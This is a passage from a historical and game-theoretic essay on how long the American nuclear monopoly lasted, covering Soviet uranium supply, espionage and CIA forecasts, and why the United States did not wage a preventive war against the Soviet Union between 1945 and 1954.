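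Groves tried to make the shortage permanent. An Anglo-American agency, the Combined Development Trust, bought up uranium abroad, and in December 1945 Groves claimed control of about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. American troops also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to become Soviet territory. They missed another 100 tons hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton found it and shipped it to the Soviet Union, and Kurchatov said that this saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor. If he was right, the find saved about as much time as the low end of Dean's estimate for Fuchs, though a year saved on the reactor did not necessarily bring the bomb forward by a year.

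The shortage eased in 1946, when Soviet prospectors found large uranium deposits in the Ore Mountains of eastern Germany. Stalin had told Kurchatov that January to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951 the project involved over 600,000 people, nearly five times the Manhattan Project's peak, and about half of them were looking for uranium or mining it. About 300 German specialists and skilled workers also helped. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, organised the production of uranium metal, but none worked on the bomb itself.

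A test requires both a working design and enough plutonium, so it can't happen until the later of the two is ready. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plutonium takes 48 months and the design takes 42 months with stolen drawings or 60 without. The drawings save the designers 18 months, but they bring the test forward by only 12, from month 60 to month 48.

The real dates also suggest that a slightly later design might have delayed the test very little. Shamberg says the designers had solved all their problems by January 1949, seven months before the test. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November, so it can have had little to spare in August. Technical trouble had earlier forced the managers to shut down their first production reactor. The designers did use the seven months for a large programme of trials, so not all of that time was spare.

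The shortage of material also made the stolen design more valuable. A uranium gun bomb is so simple that the Soviet designers would hardly have needed spies to build one, and Holloway says they would have tested one first if they had had the uranium-235. But they had no highly enriched uranium, which has a large share of uranium-235, until 1951. They could make plutonium sooner, but a plutonium bomb required implosion, which the Smyth Report left out and the spies described. It is therefore misleading to treat information and uranium as rival explanations.

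### The American forecasts

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, told Henry Stimson in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. Groves spoke of up to twenty years. The later forecasts in the table come from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005), a study by a CIA historian.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
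|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | CIA analysts | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The first Soviet test took place five days after the last of these forecasts. Burr notes that the analysts repeated the 1953 date on 20 September, after the bomb had exploded and other American officials had found traces of it.

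The CIA did worse as it learned more, mainly because it trusted pre-war geological surveys of Soviet uranium. Tight Soviet security left the analysts with little direct evidence, but they had one excellent source. A chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible use except in producing uranium metal, and shipping papers showed that it was going to Riehl's plant near Moscow. The quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for such a programme, so they set the evidence aside.

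They also assumed that spying had not helped. The CIA still held that view in July 1950, four months after a British court sent Fuchs to prison.

The dates suggest that American experience was a better guide to Soviet progress than Steury argues, but that the analysts applied it to the wrong starting point. In June 1947 they assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviet Union had just reached the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, with a first small reactor. The Americans had taken another 31 months to explode a bomb, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date. But Kurchatov's reactor had been running since 25 December 1946, and Stalin had ordered complete secrecy about it. Adding the American interval to that date gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the actual test. The close match is partly luck, but it suggests that one reliable report about the reactor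 would have improved the forecast more than any amount of geological research.

After the test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency had been off by only "a few months". That is a fair description of its 1946 forecast, but the date it had considered most probable was almost four years after the test. The Soviets themselves had planned for an earlier bomb. Kurchatov had first promised it for 1947, and Holloway puts the test twenty months behind the government's 1946 target.

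### How the Americans found out

Stalin did not announce the test, because he did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own programme. He did not know that the Americans could detect it. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, had made the air force responsible for detecting foreign nuclear explosions, and its weather aircraft were making regular patrols by the spring of 1949. That was about two years before anyone expected a foreign test, according to a document published by the National Security Archive.

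On 3 September 1949 one of these aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska with paper filters that trapped dust from the air. Technicians found the dust was radioactive. All 111 of the system's earlier alerts had natural causes, such as earthquakes, so the air force sent more aircraft to collect samples. A private company, Tracerlab, and the Los Alamos laboratory analysed the debris separately. The navy found more of it in rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington. The next routine British flight was not due until 14 September, but the British sent up special flights after an American warning and found debris too.

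A report released by the National Security Archive shows that Hillenkoetter told Truman on 9 September about the abnormal radioactivity. The scientists worked out from the mixture of fission products that a plutonium bomb had exploded in the last days of August. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. Nobody could tell from the debris how many bombs Stalin had, but an explosion in the atmosphere was much harder to hide than a reactor or a mine. Spies in the British embassy later told the Soviet government how the Americans had detected it.

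### How long the monopoly would have lasted without leaks

Even if no spy had told Moscow anything and Groves had not published the Smyth Report, the bombing of Hiroshima would still have proved that a bomb was possible, and Stalin would almost certainly have ordered a crash programme.

The shortest plausible delay is about six months. Producing uranium and plutonium would have taken a long time in any case, and Soviet physicists could have worked on implosion while they waited. This estimate optimistically assumes that they would have recognised the problem with plutonium early and made few wrong choices about reactors.

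A delay of three years is also plausible. Without the early intelligence, Kurchatov's wartime laboratory might have started later or remained even smaller, and the crash programme would have begun with less knowledge and no American results to check its own against. Its managers might have used scarce uranium on methods that did not work. Even a programme with inside knowledge could be slow. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, but it could not spend on Stalin's scale and did not test a bomb until October 1952.

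Soviet progress after 1949 points to the middle of this range. By the end of 1951, the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb of its own design and begun producing highly enriched uranium. Espionage and the experience of copying the American bomb helped with both, so both might have taken longer without that help. But work on the copy had also delayed the Soviet design.

A reasonable range for the first Soviet test without leaks is therefore early 1950 to the second half of 1952, with 1951 the most likely year. The United States would have led the Soviet Union by four and a half to seven years, most likely about six, instead of the actual four.

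## Why a temporary monopoly can lead to preventive war

Without leaks, the United States might have had about six years, instead of four, in which it could attack the Soviet Union without fear of atomic retaliation. The danger of those extra years would have depended on why a country that is ahead would start a war. War damages both sides, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end should be able to agree on a similar division of whatever is in dispute and avoid the damage. The central puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) is why they sometimes fail to agree.

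One of Fearon's answers is the commitment problem. A rising country would like to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, and the declining country would like to believe it. But no higher authority can hold the rising country to the promise, and once it is strong it will want to use its strength. The declining country can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight while it is still ahead.

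Preventive war can happen even if neither side is greedy or misinformed. In Fearon's model, each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants. The declining country may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. An American government in 1948 might have thought that Stalin would never bomb New York, and still have feared having to give way over Germany once he could.

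### A worked example

The arithmetic below simplifies the models of Fearon and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Two countries, a leader and a rival, have a prize worth 1 to divide now and another worth 1 to divide later. The prize could be influence over Europe. The leader wins a war now with probability *p*₁, and a war later, when the rival has caught up, with a lower probability, *p*₂. War reduces the leader's payoff by *a* and the rival's by *b*, whoever wins. The winner of a war now takes both prizes.

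If the leader fights now, it has a *p*₁ chance of winning two prizes and pays *a*, so it can expect 2*p*₁ − *a*.

If the leader waits, the rival will be able to fight for the second prize and expect 1 − *p*₂ − *b*. The rival won't accept less in a peaceful deal, so the leader can keep at most *p*₂ + *b* of the second prize. The rival can make concessions now to persuade the leader to wait, but it can't give away more than the whole first prize, which is worth 1. Waiting therefore gives the leader at most 1 + *p*₂ + *b*.

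The leader attacks if fighting is worth more than the best it can get by waiting, which means if

2*p*₁ − *p*₂ − 1 > *a* + *b*.

The left side is how much the rival improves its prospects in a war by waiting, and the right side is what a war would waste. In Powell's general version, too, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the two parties would save by not fighting.

In the table, *p*₂ is 0.5 and the two sides share the costs equally.

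| *p*₁ | Total costs | Leader's return from war now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.55 | War |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.60 | 1.70 | Peace |
| 0.7 | Any | 1.4 − *a* | 1.5 + *b* | Peace |

In the top row, both sides would prefer a deal to war. The leader could take 1.8 of the two prizes and the rival 0.2, while a war would leave them with 1.75 and 0.15. But the leader would have to take part of its share later, when the rival could get 0.45 by fighting and would no longer settle for 0.2. Because the leader knows this, it attacks.

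In the middle row, higher losses from war lead to peace. They make an attack less attractive to the leader and make the rival more willing to compromise later, because it would suffer losses too.

In the bottom row, the leader is ahead, but not by enough to make war worthwhile. If it waits, the rival can hand over the whole first prize, which is worth 0.3 more than a 70 per cent chance of winning it. The leader loses only 0.2 from its weaker position later. With *p*₂ at 0.5, the leader needs a better than 75 per cent chance of winning now before war can be the better choice, however small the losses from fighting.

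### How far to trust the example

Peace in the middle row depends on the leader getting at least 0.6 of the second prize. Fearon assumes that the rival, once strong, will leave the leader only just enough to prefer peace to war. That share would be 0.3, so waiting would be worth 1.3 in total and the leader would attack. In the bottom row, the leader would keep the peace even under this assumption.

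This result no longer holds when the future is longer. Suppose there are three later prizes instead of one. By waiting, the leader still gains 0.3 now but loses 0.2 on each later prize, or 0.6 in total, so war is the better choice whenever the total damage from fighting is below 0.3. Someone who expected the Soviet Union to have atomic weapons for decades would have had a stronger reason to attack than someone thinking about the next few years.

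The assumption that a war settles everything, by contrast, makes war look more attractive than it is. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the standard account never explains how fighting solves the commitment problem. A beaten rival may recover. If it recovers half the time, and the leader then gets only half of the second prize, war in the top row is worth about 1.53 instead of 1.75. That is slightly less than the leader could get by waiting, so peace becomes possible. A few dozen atomic bombs could have wrecked Soviet industry, but the United States would probably have had to occupy the Soviet Union or inspect it for many years to keep it from ever building a bomb.

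Fearon also doubts that the preventive motive often causes a war by itself. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing power, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Their fear made them more willing to risk a war over something else. If that is typical, a nuclear monopoly is most dangerous during a crisis that began for some other reason.

The end of a monopoly doesn't remove the commitment problem, because once both sides have bombs, either may gain by striking first. Powell shows that this has the same effect as a very fast shift in power, since a country that waits gives the other a chance to attack. Suppose that war destroys 30 per cent of the prize and that whichever side strikes first has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A peaceful division of the prize can just satisfy both sides. If striking first raises the chance of winning to 75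 per cent, no division can.

### How secrecy changes the calculation

American secrecy could affect the leader's side of this calculation by keeping the rival weak for longer. A longer monopoly leaves more time for crises and for the leader to build weapons. The American stockpile grew from two bombs in 1945 to 170 in 1949, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of *Tempting Fate*, Avey's study of conflicts where only one side had nuclear weapons. If growth like that raises *p*₁ from 0.7 to 0.9, a monopoly that was safe at first becomes dangerous.

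An attack is also less urgent when the monopoly has years left. A state that expects to be just as far ahead next year loses little by waiting, and it may be even stronger by then. The temptation to attack should therefore peak near the end of the monopoly, when the arsenal is largest and the advantage is about to disappear. Extra years of concealment would have postponed that point, but the United States would have reached it with many more bombs.

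Soviet secrecy hid when the American monopoly would end. Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a country that can see its rival's nuclear programme only imperfectly. Unless the two reach a deal, the country waits to attack until the rival's bomb seems imminent. It may then find that the rival already has the bomb, or it may attack by mistake. The Soviet test in 1949 surprised the Americans, because the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. A government that believes it has four more years has little reason to attack now, so Stalin's secrecy may have helped to prevent a war by hiding how little time the Americans had left. An equally large mistake in the other direction could have pushed them to decide years too early.

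### When the rival may be arming in secret

Fearon and Powell treat the shift in power as something neither government chooses, as when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns*, however, that most large and rapid shifts come from a government's decision to invest in weapons. The threat of attack may therefore persuade the rival not to arm.

Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning now, as in the low-cost case from the table, and power shifts only if the rival builds a bomb. If the rival doesn't build one, it gets 0.1 of each prize, or 0.2 in all. If the leader sees it building one and attacks, the rival can expect only 0.15, so it does better not to start. Debs and Monteiro conclude that there is peace when the leader can see perfectly whether its rival is arming. But if the rival can hide the work, it gets 0.1 now and about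 0.5 later, minus the cost of the programme, so it may be tempted to build the bomb in secret and present the leader with a finished weapon.

The leader knows about this temptation, so it may attack without firm evidence. In the same example, waiting is worth 1.8 to the leader if the rival is not arming and 1.4 if it is, while attacking is worth 1.75. If *q* is the chance that the rival is arming, waiting is worth 1.8 − 0.4*q*, so the leader attacks once *q* is above one in eight. If *q* is just above that threshold, about seven in eight attacks would hit a country that was not arming. With total costs of 0.4, the leader would attack only if it thought the rival was more likely than not to be arming.

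The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows how such a mistake can happen. The United States accused Iraq of working on nuclear weapons but found no active programme. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Pentagon, points out that Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors for years and let them work only when an invasion looked likely. His earlier obstruction had left other governments unable to tell whether he had weapons.

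A false alarm of this kind was less likely in the 1940s because American officials assumed the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb, though they were unsure how far it had got. Openness alone would not have stopped Stalin from building one. Being able to see a rival's programme deters the rival only if the country with the monopoly would really attack, and the United States had sent most of its army home. A threat that is weak now but may grow stronger also gives the rival a reason to hurry.

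More information can even make war more likely. Powell notes that British leaders became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as they grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. If American officials had known in 1948 that the Soviet test was a year away, they would have had a clearer reason to attack than they did when they expected the test to come in 1953.

### Why a secret weapon cannot deter

Deterrence works by changing what the other government expects to happen if it attacks or refuses a demand. A weapon can't do this if the other government doesn't know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) opens with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks it. An American general launches an attack before Moscow has told anyone that the machine exists.

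A hidden weapon can also cause a war by preventing a settlement. Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.05 by fighting. The leader secretly has a 90 per cent chance of winning, so it will accept no less than 0.85. The rival thinks the leader's chance is only 60 per cent, so it expects 0.35 from a war and won't let the leader have more than 0.65. No division satisfies both, though one would if the rival knew the leader's real chance of winning.

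The leader may be unable to correct the rival's mistake. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. The Russians thought Japan too weak to dare attack and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. They would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about the quality of the army, and Japan could not reveal its plan for winning without making the plan less likely to work. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that governments are more willing to reveal a secret capability when they can duplicate it and doubt that the opponent can counter it. The atomic bomb seems to fit both conditions. The United States could build more bombs after showing the world that they worked, and it kept much of their deterrent effect while hiding their designs and the size of the stockpile.

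The first Soviet bomb could not discourage an American attack while Stalin kept the test secret. A country that fears a preventive war does best to hide its programme while building a bomb and to reveal the bomb once it has one. But Stalin had no second bomb ready, so an announcement would have been partly a bluff.

### Reasons to hold back

A government may refuse to start a war because it thinks doing so is wrong. The Office of Net Assessment study considers this the most important reason the United States did not use its monopoly, and argues that few Americans saw their country as one that could attack first. In the model, this aversion adds to *a*, the leader's cost of war. That is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to test, because anyone can explain a peace afterwards by assuming the aversion was large enough. The aversion may also be weaker in a crisis, since the study suggests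 that Truman could have launched a preventive war only if events had made the Soviet Union look like the aggressor.

A rival may also deter the leader by threatening its allies. Avey cites a British estimate from March 1949 that Western countries could muster about ten divisions in Europe against a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and about four times as many at home. According to a policy paper that Truman approved in November 1948, Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. If the United States had attacked, it might therefore have lost the countries it most wanted to protect. The Soviet army was a good deterrent because, unlike a hidden weapon, it was visible to everyone.

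Finally, a nuclear monopoly may not be enough to win a war. In a simulated attack that General Curtis LeMay ordered in late 1948, American bomber crews typically missed by about three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy the target. Countries without nuclear weapons have also often resisted countries that had them. Avey counts sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear countries from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen in which neither side had nuclear weapons. These totals do not show how likely any particular pair of countries was to fight.

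The Office of Net Assessment study replies that the United States could have built more bombs and kept a larger army if it had wanted to use its monopoly. Weakness may therefore not fully explain American restraint, but a government that decided to attack in 1948 would still have had to fight with the forces it had. Weakness was also the restraint most likely to fade, because more bombs and better-trained crews would have raised *p*₁ each year the monopoly lasted.

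## How close the United States came to preventive war

Harry Truman, who was president throughout the American nuclear monopoly, never ordered an attack on the Soviet Union. How dangerous a longer monopoly would have been depends on whether he lacked the means to attack or refused to use them. A shortage of bombs would have ended within a few years, but a refusal could have lasted until he left office.

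### Bombs and aircraft

The stockpile was tiny until 1948. The table gives the number of bombs at the end of each year, using figures from *The Soviet Union versus the United States*.

| Year | Bombs | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The 170 bombs the United States had in 1949 together had less than half the explosive force of the hydrogen device it tested three years later. The stockpile grew to about 300 bombs at the end of 1950 and more than 800 at the end of 1952.

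Until mid-1948 a single bomb group at Roswell, New Mexico, flew every aircraft that could carry atomic bombs. Avey puts their number at 30 to 35, while Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, counts only 22 in 1947. These B-29s could not reach the Soviet Union from American soil, so they would have had to fly from bases abroad, and air force leaders privately accepted that some crews would not have the range to return. In 1948 a team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could get only two ready per day. At that rate, the 50 bombs of late 1948 would have taken 25 days to assemble.

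Secrecy also hindered American war planning. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs and guarded the facts about them so closely that until the end of 1947 the officers planning an atomic campaign knew little about what the weapons could do. One plan was based on having at least 100 bombs, but in June 1948 there were barely fifty.

The planners also lacked good information about where to drop the bombs. By 1947 the air force had listed about 4,000 industrial targets in the Soviet Union, but many were out of date or impossible to locate. To fill the gaps, it interviewed former soldiers in Germany, Austria and Japan who had fought against the Soviet Union. Battle reports that the United States had no agents inside the country before 1949.

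Soviet secrecy gave the bomb programme some protection from attack. The CIA did not know that Igor Kurchatov's first reactor was running, so it could hardly have directed bombers to it. To stop the Soviet bomb by force, the Americans would probably have had to attack Soviet industry as a whole.

### From Pincher to Offtackle

Military planners wrote a series of plans for war with the Soviet Union. Most of the details below come from Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000) and from Battle.

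| Plan | Date | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Pincher | 1946 | Bombers fly from Britain, Egypt and India against oil, transport and arms industries. The first atomic targets are 17 cities with 67 per cent of Soviet oil production. |
| Broiler | 1947 | Bombers drop 34 atomic bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow. |
| Halfmoon | 1948 | The United States fights alongside Britain and Canada, with Western Europe to defend. |
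| Crankshaft | 1948 | Bombers attack command centres, refineries, submarine docks, aircraft factories and power plants. |
| Offtackle | December 1949 | Atomic bombing does not defeat the Soviet Union, and Western armies have to retake Europe by land. |

The planners treated the atomic bomb as a more powerful version of the bombs they had used on Germany and Japan, and they chose similar targets. They wanted to destroy factories and regarded the suffering of nearby civilians as a bonus. Crankshaft considered attacking the population itself to break its will, but rejected the idea because nobody understood well enough how killing people affected a country's willingness to fight.

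In May 1949 a committee of officers examined whether the bombing would work. The Harmon Report, named after the general in charge, gave their findings. They assumed atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities, and expected these to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but do little to weaken the population's will. They thought the bombing might even "unify the people, and increase their will to fight". But they thought no other weapon could do such serious damage so quickly.

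An atomic campaign before 1949 offered little hope of an easy victory. The Soviet Union would have kept most of its industry and an army that could overrun Western Europe. Avey notes that such a campaign would have been no more destructive than the German invasion of 1941, which the Soviet Union had survived.

These were mainly plans for how to fight a war, whoever started it, although Gentile's title suggests they were plans for preventive war. Avey found that few senior American officials expected Stalin to attack deliberately, and most worried about a war through accident or miscalculation. The air force could have used the same target lists for a surprise attack, and Gentile is right that bombing enthusiasts saw great advantages in going first. But a military staff prepares for many wars that its government does not intend to start, so the plans are weak evidence of what Truman wanted.

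### The people who wanted to strike first

Calls to strike first began within weeks of Hiroshima. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the air force, the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed a memorandum in September 1945 that favoured prompt military action abroad if an enemy seemed to be preparing an attack. In early 1946 General Henry Arnold, commander of the army's air forces, told the *New York Times* that the only defence against an atomic bomb was to "hit it before it starts".

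That January, General Groves wrote to Congress that he saw only two acceptable outcomes: an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons, or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its allies. According to RAND, he had suggested in September 1945 that the United States attack Soviet research sites if Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control. That can't be quite right, because Baruch didn't present the plan until June 1946.

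An official board went further in December 1947. The board, chaired by MIT president Karl Compton, had observed Operation Crossroads, the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the summer of 1946. It reported that atomic weapons, together with biological and chemical ones, could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface". It wanted Americans to revise their definition of aggression so that the armed forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage.

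The Joint Chiefs sent the report to the White House with the passages on striking first in brackets, because they considered whether to strike first a political decision for the president. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, explained in a covering letter that these passages concerned a new law that would redefine aggression and make it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile points out that "retaliation" is an odd word for a strike that would come first. Most of this proposal concerns pre-emptive rather than preventive war, but a vague definition of preparing an attack could have covered almost anything the Soviet Union did.

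General Orvil Anderson, the main author of a 1947 report on the air war against Japan, wrote that an enemy commits an act of war when it "builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction". On that definition, the United States could have attacked Soviet bomb factories and called it self-defence. Anderson became commandant of the Air War College in 1947 and taught similar ideas to officers there. In April 1948, Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a senior member of the Crossroads board, advocated a preventive war that relied heavily on nuclear weapons in a secret memorandum to the navy's General Board.

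Some of the best-known advocates were civilians. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in letters and newspaper articles that the United States should use its monopoly on the bomb to keep the Soviet Union from getting one, though he doubted that such a humane democracy would do it. In the 1950s Russell denied that he had ever supported preventive war, but he admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had. He said he had hoped the Russians would give in to a threat, but that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

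The Office of Net Assessment study defends Russell's change of mind, but not his denials. Once Stalin could destroy London or New York, an American attack might have caused the catastrophe Russell wanted to prevent.

The study also lists John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, among those who sometimes argued for attacking. *Life* magazine published his most famous remark on the subject in 1957, after his death. He supposedly said that if people asked why not bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. The evidence is second-hand, and the magazine dated the remark to 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended.

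In August 1950, two months after North Korea invaded the South, the argument became public. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech, but Matthews kept his post until the following year, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland. Shortly after the speech, Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, removed him from the Air War College.

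Anderson had taught these ideas for about three years before he lost his post for saying them in public. His case shows that the government would not let a general contradict its policy in the newspapers, but that air force officers could discuss preventive war quite freely among themselves. Bernard Brodie, a leading nuclear strategist, later called the advocates "a very small but earnest minority", and none of them had the power to start a war. The air force generals among them had a professional interest in the idea, since it would have required more bombers.

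### Truman's refusals

Truman took direct control of the atomic bomb in August 1945. Wellerstein (2025) argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman had little to do with the decision to use the bomb on Japan and misunderstood the one important choice he did make. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* explains that Truman agreed to spare Kyoto and wrongly believed that Hiroshima was a military base. The bombing of Nagasaki seems to have surprised him. The next day he forbade dropping another atomic bomb without his permission, and spoke of the horror of killing so many people.

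For the next several years Truman resisted the armed forces' requests for custody of the bombs. In 1951, during the Korean War, he let them have a small number. Wellerstein thinks this was part of an unspoken bargain for the military's support when Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea, whose talk and conduct had alarmed him. Even then, Truman kept the sole authority to order an atomic attack.

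Despite his aversion, Truman approved the policy paper NSC 30 on 16 September 1948, during the Berlin crisis. It required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons in a war. By Forrestal's account, Truman said he prayed he would never have to decide to use them, but that he would do so if necessary.

Truman's budgets are better evidence of his intentions than his prayers are. In the summer of 1948, with Berlin under blockade, the armed services asked for $29 billion. Truman had set a limit of $15 billion, and in January 1949 he asked Congress for $14.24 billion. Battle reports that he feared rearmament might provoke the Soviet Union into war. A president who wanted a preventive war, or even to keep the option open, would have used the blockade to justify building up his forces, since it was the best pretext he was likely to get.

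In his memoirs Truman dismissed preventive war: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman wrote this after deterrence had become the accepted purpose of nuclear weapons, and may have made his earlier thinking look tidier than it was. But Truman had taken the same position publicly on 1 September 1950, a week after Matthews's speech, when he said in a national broadcast that Americans did not believe in aggressive or preventive war and called such war a weapon of dictators.

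### The rejection in NSC 68

By then his advisers had also examined the question in detail. After the Soviet test, Truman asked for a review of American aims and strategy. Paul Nitze, the head of policy planning at the State Department, led the small team that wrote the resulting secret paper, NSC 68, between February and April 1950. *NSC-68*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, describes how he used the paper to press for much higher military spending. Truman adopted it only after the Korean War began.

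Nitze's team were deeply pessimistic about Soviet intentions and expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. These beliefs gave them good reason to consider an early war, which they discussed but rejected. They thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. They also doubted that it would succeed, because atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. A long war would then ruin the countries the United States was trying to protect, and even a victory would not settle the contest between the two political systems.

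NSC 68 did not rule out pre-emptive war. It called for the United States to strike before a Soviet attack landed, if the attack could be detected in time.

*Background For War*, a 1950 article in Time, made much the same military argument to the general public. If American bombers wrecked Soviet cities, the Communist leaders could move into the capitals and industrial regions of Western Europe. The United States would then have to bomb those cities too, invade the continent, or leave it in Soviet hands.

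### Eisenhower considers the question

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, with a far larger arsenal than Truman had in 1949. On 8 September, less than a month after the Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen bomb, he wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of an endless arms race. He thought the cost might drive the country into war or dictatorship, in which case Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war at the best moment they could choose.

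This is probably the closest any president of the period came to endorsing the argument for preventive war in writing. But Eisenhower was describing where an endless arms race might lead, and he did not propose a date or ask for a plan.

In the spring of 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this would violate the principles on which the country was founded. In August Eisenhower told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war. Late that year he approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war and any act intended to provoke a war.

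### Stalin's caution

A crisis could have given advocates of preventive war the opportunity they lacked, so the danger also depended on how willing Stalin was to cause one. Avey's account suggests that he took few risks while only the Americans had the bomb. In August 1945 Stalin asked for an occupation zone in northern Japan and dropped the matter when Truman refused. He withdrew his troops from Iran in May 1946 after the Iranians sought American help. That year he also pressed Turkey for control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and gave up when Turkey refused with American and British support.

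The Berlin blockade was the main exception. In June 1948 the Western powers introduced a new currency in their parts of Germany, as a step towards a separate West German state. Stalin saw this as a threat to Soviet security, and on 24 June his forces cut the last land and water routes from the western zones to Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone.

Even during the Berlin blockade, Soviet officers left the Americans ways to avoid fighting. They did not shoot down the supply aircraft or jam their radar, and they kept working with Western officials at the centre that managed the air routes. They also let food, coal and other goods reach West Berlin from the Soviet zone. Soviet troops in Germany had no orders to prepare an attack. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade without having stopped the creation of a West German state.

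The American response was cautious too. Truman chose an airlift instead of sending an armed convoy through the Soviet zone. In July 1948 he sent B-29s to Britain, but none could carry atomic bombs, and Soviet leaders probably knew this from their spies. The Soviet leaders had assumed all along that the Americans would use the bomb in a war.

It is uncertain how much of Stalin's restraint came from the bomb. Avey found no direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed an American atomic attack when they made decisions about Berlin, but they strengthened Moscow's air defences less than a week after the full blockade began. After the 1949 test, Stalin said that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, "we perhaps would have gotten it 'tested' against ourselves". He also had reasons besides the bomb to avoid another world war, including his country's exhaustion.

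The timing of the Korean War fits the idea that the American nuclear monopoly had held Stalin back. North Korea attacked with Soviet support in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. But by then the Communists had also won the civil war in China, and in January Secretary of State Dean Acheson had publicly left Korea outside the American defence perimeter. Either event could have made an attack more attractive even if the Soviets had not had a bomb.

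A longer monopoly would have given the Americans more time to start a war, but if the monopoly did make Stalin more cautious, he might also have given them fewer reasons to start one.

### Why historians disagree

Historians agree that no president ordered a preventive war, but they disagree about how seriously American leaders considered one. Gentile sees the idea as an important part of military thinking before 1950. He argues that planners cared more about winning a war than deterring one, and that a doctrine built around destroying enemy industry favours whoever bombs first. His evidence is convincing for air force officers and the Crossroads board, but much weaker for Truman, who would have had to give the order.

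In 1990, Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel published a study of the question of preventive war from 1945 to 1955. RAND draws on it for several quotations from generals, which show that talk of preventive war began almost as soon as the war with Japan ended.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the temptation to wage preventive war was greatest after 1949. He called the American lead a "wasting asset", which the country had to use soon or lose. *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) reviews his later work. In it, Jervis summarises Trachtenberg's view that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had realised. Trachtenberg had doubted this himself until his research changed his mind. Betts praises him for admitting this, but thinks he makes too little of the difference between preventive and pre-emptive war.

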